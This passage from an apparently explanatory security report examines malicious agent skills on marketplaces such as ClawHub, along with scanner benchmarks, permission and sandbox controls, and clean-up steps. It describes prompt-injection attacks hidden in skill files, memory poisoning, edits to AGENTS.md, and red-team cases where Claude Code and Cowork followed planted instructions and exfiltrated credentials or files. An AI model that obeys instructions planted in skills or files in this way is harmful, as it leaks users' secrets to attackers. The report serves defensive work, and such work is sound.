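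Even a rate this low matters to an organisation that installs many skills. If a company's employees installed 200 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be between 11 and 41 per cent. But users do not choose at random. Someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool on ClawHub in early February was much more likely to find a malicious skill than someone looking for a spreadsheet tool.

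The share of skills that each marketplace flags as suspicious is more useful for planning reviews. A company that investigated every ClawHub skill with a warning would have to examine nearly half the skills on the site, and it would probably find nothing malicious in most of them.

Estimating how much damage a skill could do if it were badly made or later compromised requires a different measure. The 26.1 per cent vulnerability rate is a rough guide to how many skills deserve a closer look. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues studied, 1,306 of the 6,309 skills (21 per cent) had powerful enough access to put them in the top two risk levels, although the model detected no hostile intent in them.

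None of these rates shows whether attacks are becoming more common. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same search, with the same definition, on the same marketplaces. When Liu and colleagues updated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. At the January rate, about 2,000 of these would be confirmed malicious, but the paper reports no new testing.

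### The number of people harmed

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people harmed by malicious skills. Every rate above gives a skill that nobody installed the same weight as one that thousands of people use. For example, the 85 brand impersonations make up more than half of the malicious skills in the study that reported them, but they may have had few or no victims.

A rate weighted by installations would be more informative than the rate per skill, and it could be higher or lower. In the *Beyond Maliciousness* sample, signs of hostile intent became less common on ClawHub as downloads rose, from 4.6 per cent in the least downloaded group to 2.0 per cent in the most downloaded. On skillsmp.com, where the researchers measured popularity by GitHub stars, they found no clear trend. Attackers can inflate both download and star counts.

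As with Zenity's 1.7 million downloads, even an accurate installation count would not measure the number of victims. The rest of the evidence is spread across victims' computers, banks and the attackers' servers. Someone who loses money may never connect the loss with a skill they installed months earlier.

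## How skills are scanned and what the scanners miss

Scanners check a skill in three main ways. They search its files for known patterns, have a language model compare what the skill claims with what it contains, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Many products combine the first two.

### Searching for known patterns

A pattern scanner compares a skill's files with a list of rules and reports the matches, usually rated by severity. It needs no language model, so it is fast and takes little compute. In pattern-only mode, Cisco's scanner took 0.1 seconds per skill and NVIDIA's SkillSpector took 0.3 seconds, as measured in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

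These scanners often mistake a mention of something dangerous for an attempt to do it. A small firm called Workloft ran SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob (2026) report 276 findings rated high or critical in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. They read them all, found nothing malicious and judged 269 to be false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted a typical prompt injection to tell the agent to ignore it. The firm now runs the scanner before each installation because it blocked nine of ten malicious skills the firm had written as a test. Ten examples are too few to show how well the scanner would work against real attackers.

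Pattern scanners also miss any attack for which they have no rule, such as a plain-English instruction to copy emails to an unknown address.

### Comparing a skill's claims with its contents

A language model can read a skill's whole folder and assess whether the contents suit the skill's stated purpose. The scanner gives the model the instructions, scripts and listing details, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) shows a verdict from March on a skill that offered to check other skills. The skill's documentation advertised a connection to VirusTotal and sandbox tests, and requested an API key. GPT-5 mini rated the skill suspicious because it found that the code did only simple local checks and exempted itself from them. A search for dangerous commands could not have detected that the promised features were missing.

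Having a language model read each skill is slower but still cheap. Etteib and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, could read all 134,934 skills in their collection for $76, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In tests by Ou and colleagues, scanners with small language models mostly took 10 to 100 seconds per skill.

The typical error is to flag a legitimate skill that needs a lot of access, such as one that installs a helper program or requires a key. The model also cannot evaluate a program that the skill will download later, unless the scanner fetches it too.

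### Running a skill in a sandbox

A sandbox test needs the skill's files, an agent, and a task that will make the agent use the skill. It produces a log of what the skill did, which is better evidence than reading its code.

Running skills in a sandbox is also the slowest method. Guo and colleagues allowed up to six minutes per run when they built *MalSkillBench*. If every run took that long, one computer would need more than a year to test 100,000 skills once each.

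The main weakness is that a malicious skill may stay dormant during the test. Attacks in plain language are also hard to observe. Guo and colleagues built 3,757 skills intended to be malicious, with up to three revisions for each one that failed. Their tests confirmed the attack in 94.5 per cent of the skills that carried it in code, but in only 75.8 per cent of those that carried it in written instructions. The instructions left no trace in the system activity log, so a language model had to judge the agent's replies instead.

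Researchers have also shown that attackers can evade scanners, so a clean result is weaker evidence against a skilled attack than against a careless one.

### What ClawHub and skills.sh run

ClawHub began sending new skills to VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first malicious campaigns. Under OpenClaw's rules, the site automatically approved skills rated benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub's *nvidia-nemoclaw* listing from March, for example, shows a suspicious rating from both VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner, and one current installation. OpenClaw warned at the outset that the scans could miss well-hidden prompt injections, according to TechInformed.

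By June, a scanning system called ClawScan produced the final verdict. An OpenAI Codex agent received the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and OpenClaw's own search for dangerous code. It weighed them together with the skill's origin and moderation history, then rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings could not block a skill by themselves.

In OpenClaw's comparison of the three checks on 67,453 skills, SkillSpector flagged 48.7 per cent and VirusTotal 7.7 per cent. Yet of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. OpenClaw attributes this to VirusTotal detecting known malware, while SkillSpector checks for risky capabilities and hidden instructions. This is plausible, but the 206 verdicts are not an independent test of either scanner, because ClawScan used both scanners' results and may have weighted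 VirusTotal's more heavily.

The arrangement has changed again since then. On 21 September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal, ClawScan's risk analysis and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. By 25 November, OpenClaw no longer listed VirusTotal. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan and cannot block a skill. It also cannot inspect compiled Python files, so until Tencent fixes the problem, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one. None of the listed checks runs the skill.

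ClawHub now shows one of four results when the checks are complete:

| Result | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk | None |
| Review | The user should read the findings; the skill may be legitimate | Warning |
| Warn | A serious concern or warning sign | Stronger warning |
| Malicious | The user should not install it | That version is blocked |

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may respond to a severe finding by hiding the listing, hiding the publisher's future uploads until someone has reviewed them, or banning the account. It can lift these restrictions if the finding was a false alarm. Companies can run a similar check on their own skills with OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source program that combines several scanners.

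Three outside companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills on skills.sh, and the site shows their verdicts separately. A skill can stay listed despite a bad verdict. The "active-directory-attacks" skill was still listed in June, two months after Snyk rated it critical and Socket rated it high risk.

The checks on both sites have missed malicious skills. Around March, Wang and colleagues found 230 on ClawHub and 7 on skills.sh that nobody had publicly reported. Their ClawHub collection came partly from an archive, so some of the 230 may no longer have been available to install.

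### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that were still available to download, even though VirusTotal and ClawScan were checking the site at the time.

The two fake TradingView assistants should have been the easiest to catch because they reused ClawHavoc's setup step. In mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit gave one a Pass and listed no verdict for the other.

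A third skill, omnicogg, installed the AMOS infostealer from a server already known from ClawHavoc. The malicious command was in a file so large that many scanners would skip it, and VirusTotal rated the skill clean. Unit 42 describes ClawScan's audit as still in review, although Unit 42's own screenshot shows a Pass. A scanner that cannot read a file should report that instead of treating the file as harmless. ClawHub did not need a better scanner to catch omnicogg, because the software-security company JFrog had publicly reported it in March.

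The other two skills were money-radar, which steered users to financial products through referral links, and letssendit, which recruited agents into a pump-and-dump scheme. Neither needed malware, so a scanner would have had to identify who profited from the agent's actions to catch them.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts. ClawHub added SkillSpector on 1 June, but Unit 42 does not say whether the newer checks would have caught any of the five.

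### MalSkillBench

Scanner makers often test their products on their own examples, so their results are hard to compare. *MalSkillBench* (Guo et al., June 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

Only 703 of the malicious skills were real skills from ClawHub. Another 27 came from the test files of existing scanners, and the researchers generated the remaining 3,214. They first defined 108 types of attack by where the attack was placed, what it did and how it was inserted. A language model with its safety refusals removed then wrote examples of each type, using real harmless skills as disguises. A generated skill entered the benchmark only if the sandbox test confirmed its attack. Two reviewers checked 300 of these skills by hand and agreed with every label.

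The table gives each scanner's recall (malicious skills caught) and precision (alarms that were correct).

| Scanner | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4 | 80.5 | 937 |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7 | 71.4 | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6 | 84.6 | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0 | 56.6 | 2,542 |
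| LLM Guard | 44.6 | 59.1 | 1,215 |
| Cisco, patterns only | 35.6 | 78.5 | 384 |
| Snyk | 28.7 | 93.2 | 82 |
| Sentry, patterns only | 28.7 | 67.3 | 548 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6 | 99.5 | 4 |
| Panguard | 18.6 | 76.2 | 229 |
| SkillScan | 14.5 | 70.0 | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7 | 28.5 | 858 |

(SkillScan and SkillScan-Security are separate products, unrelated to the research system called SkillScan in *Agent Skills in the Wild*.)

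SkillScan-Security had a recall of 84.0 per cent, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless skills. Its precision was 56.6 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for a scanner that flagged every skill. Skill Security Scan did worse than chance, flagging 8.7 per cent of the malicious skills and 21.5 per cent of the harmless ones. In this test, a skill it flagged was therefore more likely to be harmless than one it did not flag.

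VirusTotal raised only four false alarms, but the choice of harmless skills favored it. They were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the site's screening, which included VirusTotal, so the selection had already excluded many skills that VirusTotal might have wrongly flagged.

Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks in written instructions than of attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 per cent of the attacks in code but 74.8 per cent of those in instructions. It caught only 35.8 per cent of the attacks that made the agent give false or biased answers, as the skill that misreported malaria figures did. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1 per cent of these. Sentry's scanner with a language model caught 97.6 per cent of the attacks in written instructions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that even the strongest scanner collapses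 on such attacks.

Guo and colleagues also tested 11 tools made for related problems. GuardDog, which detects malicious code packages, caught 15.4 per cent of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, which detects prompt injection, caught nearly all of them but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills, presumably because every skill is full of instructions. Pairing a tool of each kind did not solve the problem. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs with the highest recall flagged most of the harmless skills. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with few false alarms missed nearly every attack.

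### Why the real samples give a different ranking

VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of all the malicious skills in the benchmark but 87.9 per cent of the 703 real ones. Snyk's scanner also did better on the real ones, catching 77.2 per cent of them compared with 28.7 per cent overall. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on them, catching 74.0 per cent compared with 86.6 per cent overall.

The 703 real skills are very similar to one another. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 609 served mainly to deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of those 609, but only 3 of the 33 that mainly stole passwords and keys. The researchers also searched for more skills from the accounts behind known cases, so a prolific attacker would have supplied many samples.

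Guo and colleagues write that VirusTotal and Cisco's scanner with a language model perform best on the real samples. Their figures for individual types of attack imply that Sentry's scanner caught at least 92 per cent of these samples, which would put it ahead of VirusTotal. They are still right that a scanner can do very well on known attacks because it recognises one campaign.

The generated skills have the opposite weakness, because they cover many kinds of attack about equally, including some that criminals may rarely use. The real samples are therefore a better guide to how a scanner would have handled the known ClawHub campaigns, while the full benchmark is better for finding the kinds of attack a scanner misses.

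### Three newer detectors

MalSkills, the system that Wang and colleagues used for their marketplace count, looks for connections between a skill's files. In one of their examples, each file looks reasonable alone, but together they upload the user's cloud password. SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a set of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the password to that set, and a script uploads the set.

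MalSkills first uses 2,665 rules and a language model to list every sensitive operation, such as reading a password or contacting a server. It then maps how data flows from one operation to another. In the example, the map would show the password going from the user's computer to an outside server. Finally, MalSkills uses rules and a language model to assess whether the connected operations amount to an attack.

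In a test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills from ClawHub, MalSkills caught 92 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, caught 93 but flagged 22 harmless ones. The model was most useful for the final judgement. Without it at that step, MalSkills flagged 49 harmless skills, but removing the model from the search for sensitive operations led to only one more missed malicious skill. MalSkills caught only 70 malicious skills when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. All the malicious skills were publicly known cases, which may be easier to find with rules than new attacks.

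Etteib and colleagues designed their attention-based detector to avoid running a capable model on every word. Language models assign weights, called attention, that determine how much each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. An instruction can hijack an agent only if the agent's model gives it some weight, so Etteib and colleagues expected hostile instructions to receive more attention than most of the surrounding text.

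The system splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs and blocks of code. A very small model reads the whole skill, and the system ranks the passages by how much attention the model gives them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then examines only the top five, and the system flags the skill if any of them looks sufficiently malicious. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34. The abstract claims a tenfold saving, but having DeepSeek-V4-Flash read every skill in full would have cost $76, so the actual saving was a little over half.

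In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the system caught 11 with no false alarms, and DeepSeek without the attention step caught 10. The difference looked larger on real marketplaces. Of the 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, the attention-based system had found 109, and a full reading had found 81. Etteib and colleagues suggest that a malicious line is easier to overlook among pages of harmless documentation. But the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, so 109 out of 131 does not account for attacks that both missed. The system also tended to miss short installation commands buried in longer passages.

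Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite, published in September 2026, for organisations that do not want to send their skills to an outside AI service. It uses small models that run on an organisation's own computers. Fixed rules first collect evidence of sensitive behaviour from all the skill's files. A small model then reads SKILL.md to work out what access the skill should need, and compares the evidence with that expectation. Network access, for example, would be unexpected in a skill that tidies documents and would need a good explanation. On one benchmark, SkillLite caught 96.1 per cent of malicious skills with this comparison and 29.2 per cent without it.

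Ou and colleagues also ran SkillLite and several other scanners on *MalSkillBench*. Most of the scanners that needed a language model used the same small one, Gemma 4 E4B, which makes the comparison fairly direct. SkillSpector could not work reliably with Gemma, so it used GPT-4.1-nano.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1 | 23.0 | 97.1 |
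| Cisco, with language model | 90.7 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Skill Vetter | 88.2 | 51.1 | 35.2 |
| SkillLite | 86.9 | 5.1 | 27.4 |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 63.8 | 27.2 | 12.4 |
| SkillWard | 60.7 | 0.8 | 33.2 |
| SkillSpector, patterns only | 47.8 | 20.7 | 0.3 |
| Cisco, patterns only | 25.7 | 12.0 | 0.1 |

SkillLite's advantage is that it raises few false alarms. It caught 73.7 per cent of the 157 real malicious skills from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3 per cent but flagged more than three times as many harmless skills in that test. An organisation with enough reviewers to check the extra alarms might reasonably prefer AI-Infra-Guard.

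These figures cover the same skills as the June table but should not be combined with it, because several scanners used larger models in June. Scanner versions or settings must also have differed, because Cisco's pattern-only mode, which uses no model, caught 35.6 per cent of the malicious skills in June and 25.7 per cent in September.

The results for MalSkills and the attention-based detector come from other collections and are even less comparable. Cisco's scanner caught 93 of 100 malicious skills in the test by Wang and colleagues but only 10 of 65 in the one by Etteib and colleagues. Etteib and colleagues describe it as a keyword scanner and may have run it without a language model. They also drew their 65 malicious skills from those flagged in their own study, which favoured their system.

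### Why most alarms are false

Half the skills in these benchmarks are malicious, but on a real marketplace the share is tiny, so a skill that a scanner flags there is much more likely to be harmless.

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 200 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These rates are close to the benchmark results for MalSkills and SkillLite.

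| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 4,990 | 5,170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,810 | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 alarms, or 3.5 per cent, are correct. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each flagged skill, checking them all would take almost 1,300 hours. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would block about 28 harmless skills for each malicious one, which helps explain why ClawHub responds to most of its findings with a warning rather than a block.

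Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the scanner found all 200 malicious skills, only 3.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 5 to 0.5 per cent of harmless skills would raise that share to 26.5 per cent. Sentry's scanner had the highest recall in the June benchmark but flagged 23.4 per cent of the harmless skills. At the same rates, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms on this marketplace would be correct.

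False alarms can be rarer in a real marketplace scan than in a benchmark. When Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills with MalSkills, it raised at most 220 false alarms, alongside 400 correct ones. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500. One likely reason for the difference is that the harmless skills in the MalSkills benchmark were popular ones, which may need more access than the average skill. The benchmark also included only 100 harmless skills, too few to measure a low error rate precisely.

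An alarm still helps someone decide whether to install a particular skill. In the invented marketplace, a flagged skill is about 17 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. A skill that passes has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 500 before the scan.

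## Limiting what an installed skill can do

Some bad skills will pass every scan, so users also need to limit what a skill can do after installation.

Suppose an employee installs a calendar skill that finds free times and sends invitations. It has passed the marketplace's checks and does its job well, but its script also reads a file of the employee's stored passwords, sends the contents to an outside server, and adds an instruction to AGENTS.md for the agent to include an outside address in every future invitation.

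The table shows how five controls would affect each step.

| Control | Reading the passwords | Sending them out | Adding the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stops it if the file is out of reach | Depends on the network rules | Stops it if AGENTS.md is out of reach or read-only |
| Restricted network access | No effect | Stops it, unless an approved service can carry the data | No effect |
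| Short-lived credentials | No effect | The theft succeeds, but these credentials soon expire | No effect |
| Approval requests | Stop it if the user notices and refuses | Same | Same |
| Write protection | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the script cannot get around it |

Pinning and signatures act earlier, when a skill or an update arrives. They either block a malicious version entirely or have no effect on it.

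### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox protects whatever the user leaves outside it. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer. It recommends a separate machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), with accounts that exist only for the agent. The calendar skill would find none of the employee's passwords there, though it could still misuse the calendar. However, the employee has to maintain a second computer and move files to and from it. Few people seem willing to take even simpler precautions. OpenClaw can run its tools in a container, but most users never set this up, according to the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

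Lighter sandboxes are more convenient but protect less. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the one in Claude Code, which lets commands read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. So the calendar script could read the passwords but not send them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside this sandbox. If the agent followed an instruction in SKILL.md to open the password file with its built-in tools, the sandbox would not apply.

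Strong isolation can also hinder a company's own security staff. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and companies found that their monitoring software could not observe activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to every skill. Separate permissions for each skill would limit a calendar skill to the calendar, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the skill format does not require an agent to enforce the permissions a skill declares.

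In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces permissions. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, and the system checks every action against that list while the agent works. It refuses anything unlisted and asks the user about sensitive actions. Before a shell command runs, a small additional agent works out what access the command and its scripts will need.

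They tested this on three agent programs, using attacks from *Skill-Inject*. The attack success rate fell from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent for instructions that could be harmless in the right setting, and from 36.7 to 18.0 per cent for openly harmful ones. The agents used 24.7 per cent more tokens, and one of the three completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

This is a real improvement, but about half the danger remains, partly because the permissions are broad. A calendar skill needs network access, and a general network permission also lets it contact an attacker's server. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need lists of exactly what they allow. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes also tying permissions to the task, so that the calendar skill could send invitations when the employee asks for a meeting, but not when they ask what is on tomorrow.

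### Network limits and short-lived credentials

If the calendar skill can contact only the calendar service, it cannot send data to the attacker's server. This restriction matters most when the model fails to recognise a theft. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send out cloud credentials. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude's defences are designed to detect actions the user did not ask for, but here the user had supplied the instruction.

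Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access could have stopped this theft. That follows from how the attack worked, although the exercise did not test those limits. An instruction in a skill may cause the same difficulty, because the user chose to install the skill.

An attacker can still steal data through an approved address. Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic's own service, and outside researchers showed how to exploit this by placing a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's API key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the files through because their destination was approved. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only the current session's key.

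The calendar skill could similarly put the passwords in an event and invite the attacker. Blocking that would require a rule about what the skill may do on the calendar service, as well as which service it may contact. Network limits also need upkeep, since a new skill may fail until someone approves its addresses. A skill that researches topics on the open web can hardly work with a short list of approved addresses.

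Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. The employee's agent could receive a key that opens only the calendar and expires after an hour. In Cowork, the user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a limited key for each session, which the company can cancel separately. But the calendar skill steals stored passwords, which keep working until the employee changes them, so they need to be kept where the skill can't reach them. An attacker's program can also use a stolen key within seconds, so even an hour may be too long. Whoever sets up the accounts does most of the extra work, and some online services may not offer such keys.

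### Why approval requests lose their value

An agent can ask for approval before it runs a command. In the calendar case, the request would probably name the calendar script, which the employee expects to see. It would not mention passwords unless the agent program asked separately about each file and connection.

Most permission requests are harmless, so asking more often gets people used to approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that people read a question when it is about the work itself.

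Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automated check. Even so, the gap between the check and the testers is too large for either factor to explain easily.

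The automated check does not fully protect against malicious skills. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to evade it, and it still missed 7 per cent after improvements. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models that used the check. This is weak evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. None of these tests used installed skills.

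The best way to get users to consider permission requests carefully is probably to show them fewer. Anthropic found that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the sandbox. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

### What pinning and signatures prove

Pinning the calendar skill to the version the company reviewed prevents the theft if the author added the malicious code later, but keeps that code installed if the reviewer missed it.

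The agent has to check that a skill's files match the pinned version, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do. OWASP recommends recording a hash of each installed skill and raising an alert if it changes. Pinning also delays fixes, so someone has to review updates and decide which to accept.

A pin doesn't cover a web page that the skill tells the agent to read. In *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, the security company Mend.io suggests saving a copy of the page with the reviewed skill. This would have defeated AIR's brand-landingpage demonstration, but the saved instructions would gradually go out of date.

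A skill's publisher can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the skill's files. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character in the files has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the publisher's secret key signed these exact files.

A signature does not show that the files are safe. The calendar skill's author can create a key and sign the password-stealing code with the rest of the skill. The account behind the fake "Yahoo Finance" tool could have signed all 314 of its malicious skills. Honest authors can also sign careless scripts, and anyone who steals an author's key can use it to sign anything. In the TrojanPony campaign, the attackers used a genuinely signed Notepad++ program to load their own unsigned code.

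Signatures help against impersonation, provided the user knows which key belongs to the real publisher. They would also let a marketplace reject everything signed with a key known to be stolen. OWASP advises marketplaces to reject unsigned skills and lists signing as a main defence against malicious ones, which overstates what signing can do. OWASP's sample code also checks only one file. If only SKILL.md were signed, an attacker could replace the scripts without invalidating the signature.

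### Protecting the standing instruction files

*Your Agent, Their Asset* tested a simple form of write protection on OpenClaw. The researchers told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and standing instruction files, and to wait for the owner's approval. They then tried malicious changes and legitimate ones, such as recording a refund policy.

Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0 to 5.0 per cent, and the share of legitimate changes fell from 100 to about 6 per cent. The agents stopped making nearly all changes and were no better at telling the two kinds apart. If the owner is available to approve the legitimate changes, they may be delayed rather than blocked, but the owner could come to approve them as automatically as any other request.

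This protection would not stop the calendar skill, because its script writes to AGENTS.md without going through the model. *Your Agent, Their Asset* found a similar weakness in a security skill that gave the agent a checklist to follow before acting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks through installed skills still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time, down from 88.5 per cent without the checklist.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* proposes making configuration files read-only during normal work and requiring the user to confirm any change. The operating system has to enforce this lock. The proposal is untested, but it should stop a skill's script from changing the files as long as the script cannot remove the lock.

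Leaving MEMORY.md open so that the agent can keep learning creates a serious gap, even if the owner locks AGENTS.md and SOUL.md. In the OpenClaw tests, planting false memories raised the average attack success rate from 24.6 to 74.4 per cent, a larger increase than changes to the agent's identity and rules produced.

### Cleaning up after a malicious skill

Deleting the calendar skill would leave the attacker with the passwords and the agent with the extra line in AGENTS.md. A fuller clean-up has five steps:

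1. Stop the agent, disconnect the computer from the network, and save the logs and a copy of the skill as evidence.
2. Use a different computer to replace every credential the skill could have read, and sign out of all open sessions. An infostealer still running on the first computer could capture the new passwords.
3. Delete the skill. Check AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and the other installed skills for text that nobody can account for.
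4. Look for scheduled tasks, added SSH keys, hooks in the agent's settings, and outside applications that have gained access to the user's accounts.
5. If a hostile program ran, or nobody can tell whether one did, erase the computer and reinstall everything.

The fourth step covers changes like the login key that evilweather tried to add and the hook that project-init installed. Microsoft warns that an attacker may keep control through such settings without leaving any malware behind. It recommends regular backups of the agent's files so that rebuilding is quick. A backup made after the calendar skill ran would contain the hostile line, so the owner needs either to use a backup from before the installation or to check the files before restoring them.

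OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* covers stopping the agent, replacing keys, and checking logs, conversation records and recent settings. It does not mention standing instruction files, scheduled tasks or SSH keys, so someone who followed it exactly could miss the line in AGENTS.md. OWASP's checklist adds telling the marketplace and looking for signs that the attacker reached other computers. The employee should also check which invitations went to the outside address, because those may have exposed other people's plans.

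### Catalogues, reviews and records in organisations

A company can relieve its employees of many of these decisions with an internal catalogue of approved skills. Someone reviews the calendar skill once, stores that version on the company's own server and blocks installation from elsewhere. OWASP recommends recording each skill's name, version, hash, installation date and last scan, and who installed it. Knowing who installed a skill matters when people leave, because the skill can keep using a former employee's credentials.

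The catalogue is only as good as its reviews, and employees will look for ways around it if approval takes weeks. Microsoft suggests searching company computers for installed skills and comparing them with the approved list, which also helps find skills whose names imitate those of approved ones.

The most authoritative official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agents in general, but much of it applies directly to skills. The agencies recommend:

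- an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure
- credentials that expire when the job is finished
- human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, with people rather than the agent deciding which actions those are
- logs that the agent cannot change
- a tested plan for incidents and a way to return to an earlier, working version.

They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. Many companies would find this hard to accept, since even an employee's calendar can reveal a planned merger or a medical appointment.

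Logs of an agent's actions help investigators find out which files a skill opened and where it sent data. They are less useful for noticing a theft as it happens. Anthropic points out that when a hostile instruction has misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. For example, the extra invitee added by the calendar skill would look like any other guest in the log.

Most of this advice is untested for skills. The guidance from OWASP, Microsoft and the national agencies doesn't measure how often signatures, pinning, short-lived credentials or internal catalogues prevent attacks, or how often a clean-up finds everything. There are good reasons to expect the measures used for code packages to help with skills too, but attackers still often get into npm and PyPI, so Mend.io overstates the case when it argues that the software industry has already solved most of these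 problems for packages. The agencies write that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably.
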